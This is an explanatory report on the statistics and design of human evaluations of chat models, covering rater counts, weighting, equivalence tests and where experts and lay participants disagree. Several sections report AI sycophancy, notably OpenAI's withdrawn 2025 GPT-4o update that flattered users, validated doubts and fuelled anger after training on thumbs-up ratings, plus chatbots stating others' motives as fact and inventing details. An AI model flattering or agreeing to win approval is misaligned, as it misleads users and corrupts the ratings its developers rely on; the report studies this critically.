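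A stable ranking of the models usually takes fewer raters than a stable estimate of the gaps between them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large pairwise study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, compared rankings from smaller groups of its raters with the ranking from the full data. The correlation reached 0.95 at about 200 raters with five systems and at about 100 with seven.

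A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach in a longer list, which helps explain why more systems needed fewer raters. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a list of five, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. The study warns against reading much into small differences between neighbouring systems.

### Weighting to census data

Petrova and colleagues build the weighting into the same statistical model. It gives each chat model an overall skill and adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The adjustments for each characteristic average zero across its groups, and the statistical model keeps them small where there is little evidence that groups differ. To estimate how the whole population would judge a chat model, they average its adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census population. They multiply the result by 1/√3, or 0.58, to keep the combined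 effect of the three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one, then add it to the overall skill.

Suppose a model has an overall skill of 0.50 and age adjustments of +0.40 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle group and −0.40 for the oldest, each multiplied by 0.58 before being added to the overall skill. The model's skill is then 0.73 among the youngest judges and 0.27 among the oldest. If the groups make up 25%, 35% and 40% of adults, the average adjustment is −0.06, and the weighted skill is 0.50 − 0.58 × 0.06, or about 0.47. That figure is right for the whole population but misleading for the youngest and oldest groups, so a company whose customers are mostly retired should use the oldest group's figure.

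By adding the adjustments together, researchers can estimate preferences for combinations of groups that have few participants. HUMAINE had very few observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, but many more from Black participants and from Reform supporters overall. However, the model would not capture a preference found only among Black Reform supporters.

Weighting also makes a result less precise. Suppose half of a study's 1,000 participants are under 55, but three-quarters of the population are. Each younger participant then counts as 1.5 people and each older one as 0.5. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² ÷ 1,250, or 800. Quotas matching the population would have avoided this loss, which is equivalent to 200 participants.

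### How many participants?

For a simple comparison, a researcher needs to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose two groups of tenants each rate letters from one model on a five-point scale, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a difference of 0.3 points would matter. The usual aim is 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of people in each group is then

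n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is 15.68 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group and 350 in total. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, about 700 per group. A study with 20 people per group can reliably detect only very large differences.

Having each person rate both models can save a lot of money. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 88 people are enough to detect the same difference of 0.3. The saving depends on that correlation, which a pilot can estimate, and on whether people would rate the second letter the same way without having seen the first.

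### Repeated raters and tasks

The formula assumes that every rating is independent, but most studies collect several from each person. Suppose 40 participants each rate ten letters from one model, and a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from differences in how strict the participants are. The 400 ratings then carry only as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 143, independent ones. A researcher who analyses them as 400 independent ratings will overstate how certain the result is.

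*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this mistake in simulations based on real ratings. In one dataset, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two models that predict such judgements, one of them made worse by randomly changing 30% of its answers. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In a dataset of social media comments, four of the eight measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to reach significance.

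For comparing average satisfaction, it is better to spread single ratings over many conversations than to collect several ratings for each one. The recommendation to collect more ratings per item is based on simulated models meant to reproduce people's judgements, including how much people disagree, which a single rating can't show. Even in those simulations, some simpler measures worked best with one rating per item.

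A mixed model is the standard way to analyse repeated ratings. It treats each rating as the sum of the chat model's average, adjustments for the participant's strictness and the task's difficulty, and unexplained variation. If participants might also differ in how much they prefer one chat model to another, the researcher should include those differences too. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the American standards agency NIST, use similar models for automatic benchmarks, where questions vary in difficulty but there are no raters.

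The analysis needs to include tasks because extra participants don't make up for too few tasks. If 1,000 people all rate letters about the same deposit dispute, the researcher will know which model handles that dispute better, but the other model might still do better on a dispute about mould.

### When a 4 isn't twice a 2

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so we know their order but not the distances between them. Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose 40% of people rate model A at 2 and 60% rate it at 5, while 30% rate model B at 3 and 70% rate it at 4. A has the higher average, 3.8 against 3.7. But if the step from 2 ("dissatisfied") to 3 ("neither") matters most to people, the five ratings might be worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. B would then have the higher average, 4.35 against 3.8.

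Ordinal models estimate the steps from the data instead of assuming that they are equal. One of them, the many-facet Rasch model, also allows for strict raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for ratings of summaries:

log(chance of the next rating up ÷ chance of this rating) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question, and τ is the size of the step between the two ratings. Each extra unit of strictness divides a rater's odds of choosing the higher rating by 2.7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the same kind of model to people's ratings of AI summaries, so that a summary doesn't get a lower score just because a strict person rated it.

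Researchers can't use an ordinal model to decide whether one delighted tenant makes up for one who got nothing useful, so it is worth publishing how many people chose each rating alongside any average. In the example, readers would see that 40% of people were dissatisfied with A and nobody with B.

### Showing that two models are equally good

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equally good, since a small study can miss a large difference. Suppose 20 people rate each model, the standard deviation is 1 and the averages differ by 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so either model could be better by half a point.

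To claim that a cheaper model satisfies people just as well, or that a chatbot's emotional support is as good as a person's, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test checks whether the data rule out a difference beyond that margin in either direction. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error on each side.

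With a margin of 0.3 and 175 people per group, an observed difference of 0.1 has a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so the models pass the equivalence test. If the difference were 0.15, the interval would extend to 0.33 and they would fail, but the difference wouldn't be significant either, so the result would be inconclusive. If the models really are identical, the researcher needs about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent.

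The equivalence margin should be set in the preregistered plan, because almost any two models will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. It should also depend on what the models are used for. A half-point difference in satisfaction may not matter for film recommendations, but it could matter a great deal to people who use a chatbot when they are distressed.

Two models can also be both significantly different and equivalent if people prefer one, but by too little to matter. With 2,000 people per group, a difference of 0.1 is significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, which is within an equivalence margin of 0.3.

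## What do experts notice that participants miss?

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) used an equivalence test to compare two styles of emotional support from the same model. Participants rated replies in the voice of a friend and in the voice of a therapist as equally helpful, but the friend's replies more often agreed with the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame. When asked to look for this agreement, participants missed 40% of the instances that two clinically trained raters had both found.

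### Comfort and agreement

The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine things a reply might do, which a factor analysis sorted into three groups.

Soothing means comforting users, for example by telling them that their feelings are understandable. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation, for example that a colleague who snapped may have been under stress. Endorsing means adopting the user's view of events or of who is at fault. A reply can soothe without endorsing, as in "It makes sense that you feel hurt". "They clearly don't respect you", an example from the study's rubric, is endorsing because it states another person's motives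 as fact.

Two LLM judges scored nearly 9,000 replies. Replies in the friend and therapist voices were both more soothing than the default. The friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more. The gap between the two voices was moderate. For example, the share of replies that stated somebody's motives or a future outcome as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend.

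Two experts from a university counselling programme then judged 60 of the replies, and 94 American participants from Prolific judged the same replies and 30 more. Each participant read one post and its three replies, marked which of the nine behaviours each reply contained, and rated its helpfulness from 0 to 4. About three participants judged each reply. Where both experts agreed, the researchers compared their judgement with the participants' majority vote.

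| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between participants' average and experts' average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Instances confirmed by both experts that participants caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| False alarms, where both experts saw nothing | 41% | 20% | 14% |

The 60% figure comes from 18 of 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The study can't show that endorsement is harder to catch than reframing.

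The false alarms also suggest a milder conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Participants marked soothing freely, catching most of it but often reporting it where the experts saw none. They were much more reluctant to mark endorsement. The detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 45 points for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsing. By that measure, participants could tell when a reply endorsed the user's view about as well as when it soothed, but they needed more convincing before they marked endorsement.

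Recruiting more participants per reply would help only a little. If every instance is equally hard to spot and participants judge independently, each person must catch about 57% of instances for a majority of three to catch 60%. A majority of nine would then catch 66%. Counting any instance marked by at least one of three people would catch about 92%, but it would raise the false-alarm rate from 14% to roughly 55%.

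The experts are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Using only the cases they agreed on removes many of the doubtful ones, but two people with the same training may miss the same things. Some of their disagreement may come from the rubric, which confusingly offers "No endorsement" as the lowest severity level after a rater has marked this kind of endorsement as present.

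The LLM judges agreed with the experts' average on endorsement more closely than the participants did (0.63 and 0.65). However, the researchers had used one judge's scores to pick replies that varied widely in endorsement, which tends to raise agreement.

The friend voice averaged 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist voice 2.78, on a scale from 0 to 4. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.08 to 0.27, inside the preregistered margin of 0.5. That margin is generous, but the interval would also fit within a margin of 0.3. People found the two voices similarly helpful, but endorsement may still affect ratings, because the voices also differed in how much they reframed and soothed, and the effects of these differences may have cancelled out. A more direct test would give people two replies to the same post that differ only in endorsement.

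The participants were also outside raters reading a stranger's post. The person who wrote it knows the friend or manager in question and might spot an unfounded claim about them, but also has more reason to welcome it, so first-hand ratings could be higher or lower. Chi and colleagues didn't measure the replies' effects on anyone, and they accept that endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly.

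### Whose judgement matches the person in distress?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations about personal troubles in which people, not models, wrote the supportive messages. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions about the conversations, such as how far the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

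The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement with the experts was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. Another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged them to say more, and the fourth that it showed understanding. An hour of training doesn't seem to be enough to remove such differences, since the crowdworkers for one of the four sets of conversations had received it and still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed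 with each other.

But for one set of conversations, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine questions for that set, crowdworkers agreed with these support-seekers more than experts did (median weighted kappa 0.33, against 0.11 for experts). Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness. This could plausibly explain the agreement, because weighted kappa is higher when two groups give similarly high ratings, even if they disagree about which replies were best. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would help to test this explanation.

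On this evidence, expert ratings are no substitute for asking people how supported they felt. The experts are better at identifying what a reply does, such as dismissing a feeling or stating a guess as fact, which can happen even in a reply that makes someone feel better.

### Errors that take work to check

Factual errors are usually objective, unlike dismissiveness, which is partly a matter of opinion. The best-known evidence that participants overlook them comes from models that are now very old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of Prolific participants checked each output for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own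 standards.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusals lowered it much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the text the model had been given. A refusal is obvious, while checking a fact may mean opening another page. But the participants who rated quality never said which errors they had seen, so this comparison can't distinguish people who missed the errors from people who noticed them and didn't mind.

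The study also found a halo effect, which suggests that asking about accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that participants will judge it independently. As an attention check, participants sometimes saw an answer to an unrelated request. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it less factually accurate, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

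*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small fact-check of 50 cases in which people judged their own conversations. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Another user, who knew a lot about Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. That user had the knowledge to recognise an error and the patience to look for one, but most study participants lack at least one of these.

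In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) worked with five Indian civil-society organisations to design a test of health chatbots. Fifteen paid data workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue and how to control diabetes without tablets. Then 23 workers judged three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion.

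The workers said they found accuracy hard to judge, even though they were asked only for their general impression. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts. This seems right, because someone who asks about papaya leaves without knowing the answer can't easily judge whether the response is accurate.

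The study reports no ratings from clinicians, so it can't show how many errors the workers missed. According to the study, the workers penalised subtle factual errors that LLM judges overlooked. The workers did give lower and more varied marks than the LLM judges, and the two sets of marks correlated at only about 0.13. But without an independent check of the facts, we can't tell whether the lower marks went to the answers with errors.

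### Confident wording

People who can't check a claim may rely on how sure it sounds. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. The three researchers checked 300 outputs themselves, looking for each kind of error. Participants reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

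Participants reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but that doesn't mean assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since a good answer may sound assured because it has substance. The researchers who served as experts were also testing their own hypothesis, so the experiment would be stronger with independent fact-checkers.

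In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of a model's explanations more precisely, by swapping words like "might" for words like "clearly". Each of 800 MTurk workers read one explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable or not. Some explanations were sound, while in others the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

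| What the researchers had done | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| Removed a step | 39% |
| Added a contradiction | 69% |
| Invented a detail | 66% |

When the wording was hedged, 50% of workers reported an error, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 41% for confident wording. These figures apparently include the sound explanations, because the average for the three kinds of flaw alone is 58%, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made workers miss real flaws. Workers' trust in the model hardly changed with tone (2.56 to 2.70 on a seven-point scale), so a researcher who asked only about trust would have missed the difference.

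The MTurk sample is a reason for caution, because MTurk had by far the highest rate of suspicious responses when Zhang, Walatka and colleagues compared survey platforms. The explanations also came from GPT-4V, an old model, but this probably matters less than usual because the researchers edited them heavily.

The results on missing steps may be the most useful part of the study for anyone choosing between participants and a rubric. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. Models also had difficulty with omissions. They found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a description of the kinds of error to look for, with no more false alarms. Park and colleagues didn't test such a description with people, but a rubric gives experts the same help, and with it the tenant in the deposit example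 would have learned that letter B leaves out the dispute scheme. Some of the missing steps may also have seemed too obvious for leaving them out to count as an error.

A newer experiment (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) used answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The problems were science and mathematics questions from a very hard Indian entrance exam. The Prolific participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

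People who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them. Those who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 65%, and those who saw a separate argument for the answer accepted 66%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The effect of the model's reasoning seems less worrying than that, because acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 76% while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at roughly 54%. The separate argument raised acceptance of wrong answers a little, to about 57%.

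Participants who saw arguments both for and against an answer did better at rejecting wrong ones, accepting about 47% of them. With only 25 people in each group, any of these differences could be due to chance. But even with money at stake, people in every group accepted nearly half or more of the wrong answers, so reading carefully did not make up for being unable to check them.

### Does length mislead people too?

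Long answers may impress participants as confident ones do, but the evidence is thinner. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, in which people preferred the chatbot's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of the chatbot's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this to the chatbot's wordy, chatty style. But people still preferred the human answers more often than not, and wordiness was only one of many differences between the two sets of answers.

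Length can raise expert rubric scores too, so HealthBench Professional corrects for it. Hamna and colleagues addressed this in advance by giving all three models the same word limit.

### Trained writers and other readers

Experts and participants can also disagree about style when there are no errors to find. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people with postgraduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated people from Prolific compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

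Trained writers and Prolific readers reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the writing. The paper's odds ratios imply that the trained writers preferred the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the Prolific readers about 57%. The trained writers also strongly favoured the human-written excerpt for how well it captured the author's style, while the Prolific readers had no clear preference.

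The trained writers agreed moderately with one another about quality (kappa of 0.41), but the Prolific readers barely agreed at all (0.08). The Prolific readers' small average preference for AI writing could still be real, since individual preferences can vary widely around an average, but we can't infer much from it about what any particular reader prefers.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. After this training, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, with trained writers choosing them for quality 58% of the time and Prolific readers 70%. The experts therefore objected to how the models wrote from instructions alone, not to anything a model can't avoid. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same pattern with 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred human writing in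 82.7% of cases before the extra training and AI writing in 62% after it, while the lay judges preferred AI writing throughout.

One possible reason is that experts recognise stock phrases. A phrase is only a cliché to someone who has read it many times, and people with writing degrees have usually read more fiction. Before the extra training, trained writers disliked excerpts more when software identified them more confidently as AI-written, and this effect was much weaker among the Prolific readers. The density of clichés and similar features accounted for only 16% of the effect on the trained writers, so they must also have been reacting to other things.

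The Prolific readers' judgements of the excerpts can't be called wrong in the way that accepting a false claim about dengue can. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may have preferred work by people with similar training. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should probably ask general readers, while trained readers are better placed to tell a novelist whether a draft is full of stock phrases.

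### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Participants may also fail to object to an answer because it agrees with them. A model that flatters people or tells them what they want to hear is called sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

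OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a model update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users and release the update.

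The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI used user approval both to train the update and to decide whether the result was good. During training, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, which makes a model give more of the kinds of answer that people rate highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will agree more, and that will look like an improvement on a test based on similar ratings.

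In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it. More usefully, OpenAI later committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how much users preferred the update. The expert testers also designed model behaviour and were not therapists or doctors. Still, they noticed something was wrong when the users' ratings didn't show it.

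### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Experiments broadly support OpenAI's explanation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies about conflicts with other people. People who received sycophantic replies rated their quality about 0.4 points higher and were 0.5 points more willing to use the model again. They were also 1.1 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. In a study that asked only about quality and willingness to return, the sycophantic model would have looked better.

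People also choose sycophantic models after trying alternatives. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic model, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance.

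People who chose the sycophantic model were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging model more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So participants did notice some of the difference, but a single question about which model they preferred would not have shown this. Asking about satisfaction and perceived usefulness separately takes little effort and helps show whether people prefer a model for its company or its advice.

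The most recent of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), had people discuss opinions with a model that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its ordinary settings. The objective version had the lowest average satisfaction, 3.76 out of 5. The ordinary version had the highest, 4.41, and adding sycophancy to it made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or respect. Either the ordinary model was already as agreeable as people wanted, or they disliked something else about the objective one, such as a cold manner. A developer who finds that users dislike a less sycophantic model should check that it is still polite before concluding that they want flattery.

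People can recognise strong sycophancy when they are asked about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had participants rate chatbots that were either high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings were 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the gap was almost as large for uncritical agreement alone. Chi and colleagues also asked participants directly about agreement, but the participants missed 12 of the 30 instances, most likely because GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more subtly, in measured language and alongside real comfort. Developers can probably rely on participants to catch a chatbot that gushes, provided they ask. To catch one that calmly agrees that a user's sister acted on purpose, they also need trained raters, or an LLM judge checked against trained raters.

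## What do participants notice that rubrics miss?

When participants like an answer that has a low rubric score, they may have overlooked a mistake, as some of Chi and colleagues' participants did. But the rubric may also be flawed. It may omit something users care about, or give its criteria untested weights. It may include criteria that every decent answer meets, or apply the same standard to answers for very different people.

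### Advice that people can't follow

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied LLM advice for people whose partners use phones, shared accounts or trackers to monitor or harass them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, that were built for survivors of abuse. Two researchers checked 268 answers against trusted sources, rated their accuracy, completeness and safety, and found fault with 86% of them.

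The researchers asked survivors to rate whether they could act on the advice, because they thought only survivors could judge that. They screened 1,133 people on Prolific by asking about bad experiences with technology, without mentioning partners or abuse, and 114 survivors completed the main study. Each read five questions with a chatbot's answers, then rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The questions came from research papers and online forums, so the survivors were rating answers to other people's questions, but they had been in similar situations.

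Survivors had the most confidence in Aimee's answers, but the experts rated those answers the least safe. On a scale from 0 to 3, survivors' average confidence was 2.35 for Aimee's answers and 1.98 for Ruth's, which was the lowest of the four. The experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54% of GPT-4o's. An answer could be unsafe because it lacked a warning, for example that a partner who loses access to someone's phone may become more abusive.

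Length may explain part of the clash. Survivors complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, compared with 7 about Aimee. Ruth puts a standard preamble in every answer, and one of its replies ran to 692 words. The experts' criteria did not penalise length. Each added warning makes an answer safer by the experts' standard but harder for a frightened person to take in.

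Survivors also mentioned cost, technical difficulty and stress. When GPT-4o suggested getting a separate phone plan, one participant pointed out that their spouse paid the bills and would want to know why. Experts and survivors sometimes objected to the same advice for different reasons. Experts marked answers down for recommending radio-frequency detectors to find hidden devices because these mostly don't work, while survivors said the detectors were expensive and complicated.

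The two groups agreed about the danger of provoking a partner. Survivors raised it 72 times, and the experts recorded 80 cases where an answer should have warned about it but didn't.

### Why 22 perfect answers aren't enough

The experts found nothing wrong with 22 of the answers used to compare their judgements with the survivors' ratings. Survivors rated these about the same as the others, with no statistically significant difference in confidence or difficulty. The study was too small to show that quality as judged by experts makes no difference to users.

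Prakash and colleagues divided each chatbot's answers into perfect and imperfect ones and made all 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight groups. Aimee had only two perfect answers, with three or four ratings each. Given how much ratings of Aimee varied, comparing its perfect and imperfect answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 points, more than twice the 0.37-point gap in confidence between the best and worst chatbots. Pooling all 22 perfect answers would give about 70 ratings, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.3 if the ratings were independent, so even then a difference that mattered could easily go undetected. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of perfect answers may explain the result.

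A larger study with the same result still wouldn't show that survivors can't recognise good advice, since nobody asked them whether the advice was accurate. "Imperfect" also covers everything from a missing tip to dangerous advice. Testing whether survivors' confidence falls as the experts' list of faults gets longer would be more informative, and would use all the answers instead of only 22.

### Who writes the criteria

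Experts may leave length and cost out of a rubric because they don't think of them when they write it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian, nutritionist, tutor or teaching assistant. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first from the request alone and again after reading three models' answers. Five language models did the same.

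| Request | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this breakfast cereal suitable? | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the possible impact of the added sugar |
| What should I eat with Crohn's disease? | Work out how much to drink from body weight | Explain what Crohn's disease is and does | Give clear dietary advice suited to the person |
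| Give a hint for this equation | Offer another approach, using the order of operations | Start from the beginning and show the student where they are | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |

Before seeing any answers to the nutrition requests, the lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual layout, while the dietitians wrote none. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about layout and 4.2 about whether the answer was understandable, which they also hadn't mentioned at first. They evidently cared about readability but didn't think of it until they read the answers. The lay users made a more serious omission, as they wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet at either stage.

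The models' criteria mostly repeated the request or described the answers the models had just been shown. A rubric written this way can reward an answer's mistakes. The models' criteria also contradicted those of experts. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

The averages are rough because each group had only five people, but other research also finds that models write poor rubrics. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written criteria with human ones improved the accuracy of LLM judges by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. In another test they describe, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

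### One standard for different readers

Even a complete list of criteria can fail if readers need different things. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students use a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The researchers set the tasks, but the students wrote their own questions and stated how much they knew about each one, from novice to expert. They then rated two answers to each question, an ordinary one and one adapted to their stated level. Across 1,270 questions, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adapted ones, and most students rated the adapted answers higher.

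Sixteen of the students later rated new answers to questions they had asked before, this time from GPT-5.3.

| Student's stated level | Questions | Ordinary answer | Adapted to stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 |

Adapting the answers made no difference at the intermediate level, probably because the ordinary answers were already written for that level. The figures for experts are based on only 25 questions, but the pattern makes sense. Under a criterion such as "defines the technical terms", an answer earns the same points whether the reader needs the definitions or has to skip past them.

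Researchers could write a different rubric for each level of expertise, but graders can't always tell a user's level from the question. One student, a self-described expert, asked a chatbot to explain everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. A model that saw only the wording classified the student as a novice. It guessed correctly when it also had a record of how fluently the student had typed the technical terms. A grader with only a transcript wouldn't have that record.

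Park, Tark and Gong did not score the answers with a rubric, so they can't show that a rubric would have ranked the two answers differently. The students had also just stated their level and may have favoured whichever answer seemed to match it.

### Points for spelling

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how much a total score depends on which criteria it includes. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six by school students and 24 by language models, on sixteen criteria worth 100 points in total. The models averaged 71.8 and the students 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points.

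Correct spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or almost 45%. The models received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for formal style in 70 of 72, so these criteria can't separate one model from another, although they do separate models from schoolchildren. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that criteria an answer either meets or fails are good for telling poor answers from acceptable ones, but much worse for telling good answers from excellent ones.

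Students did better on natural phrasing and on the two creativity criteria, where they led by a combined 3.81 points. The models were 22.16 points ahead on everything except creativity, so the creativity criteria would have to count almost six times as much for the students to draw level. The weights still affect the size of the models' lead. Half of the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on, and nobody had validated the new weights.

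The rubric also applies the same standard to every age, so a flawless essay earns full marks even if no ten-year-old would write it. Although told to write as primary, middle or high school pupils, the models outscored real pupils by 24.75 points at primary level and 8.63 at high school level. With only two student essays per level, these gaps are rough estimates.

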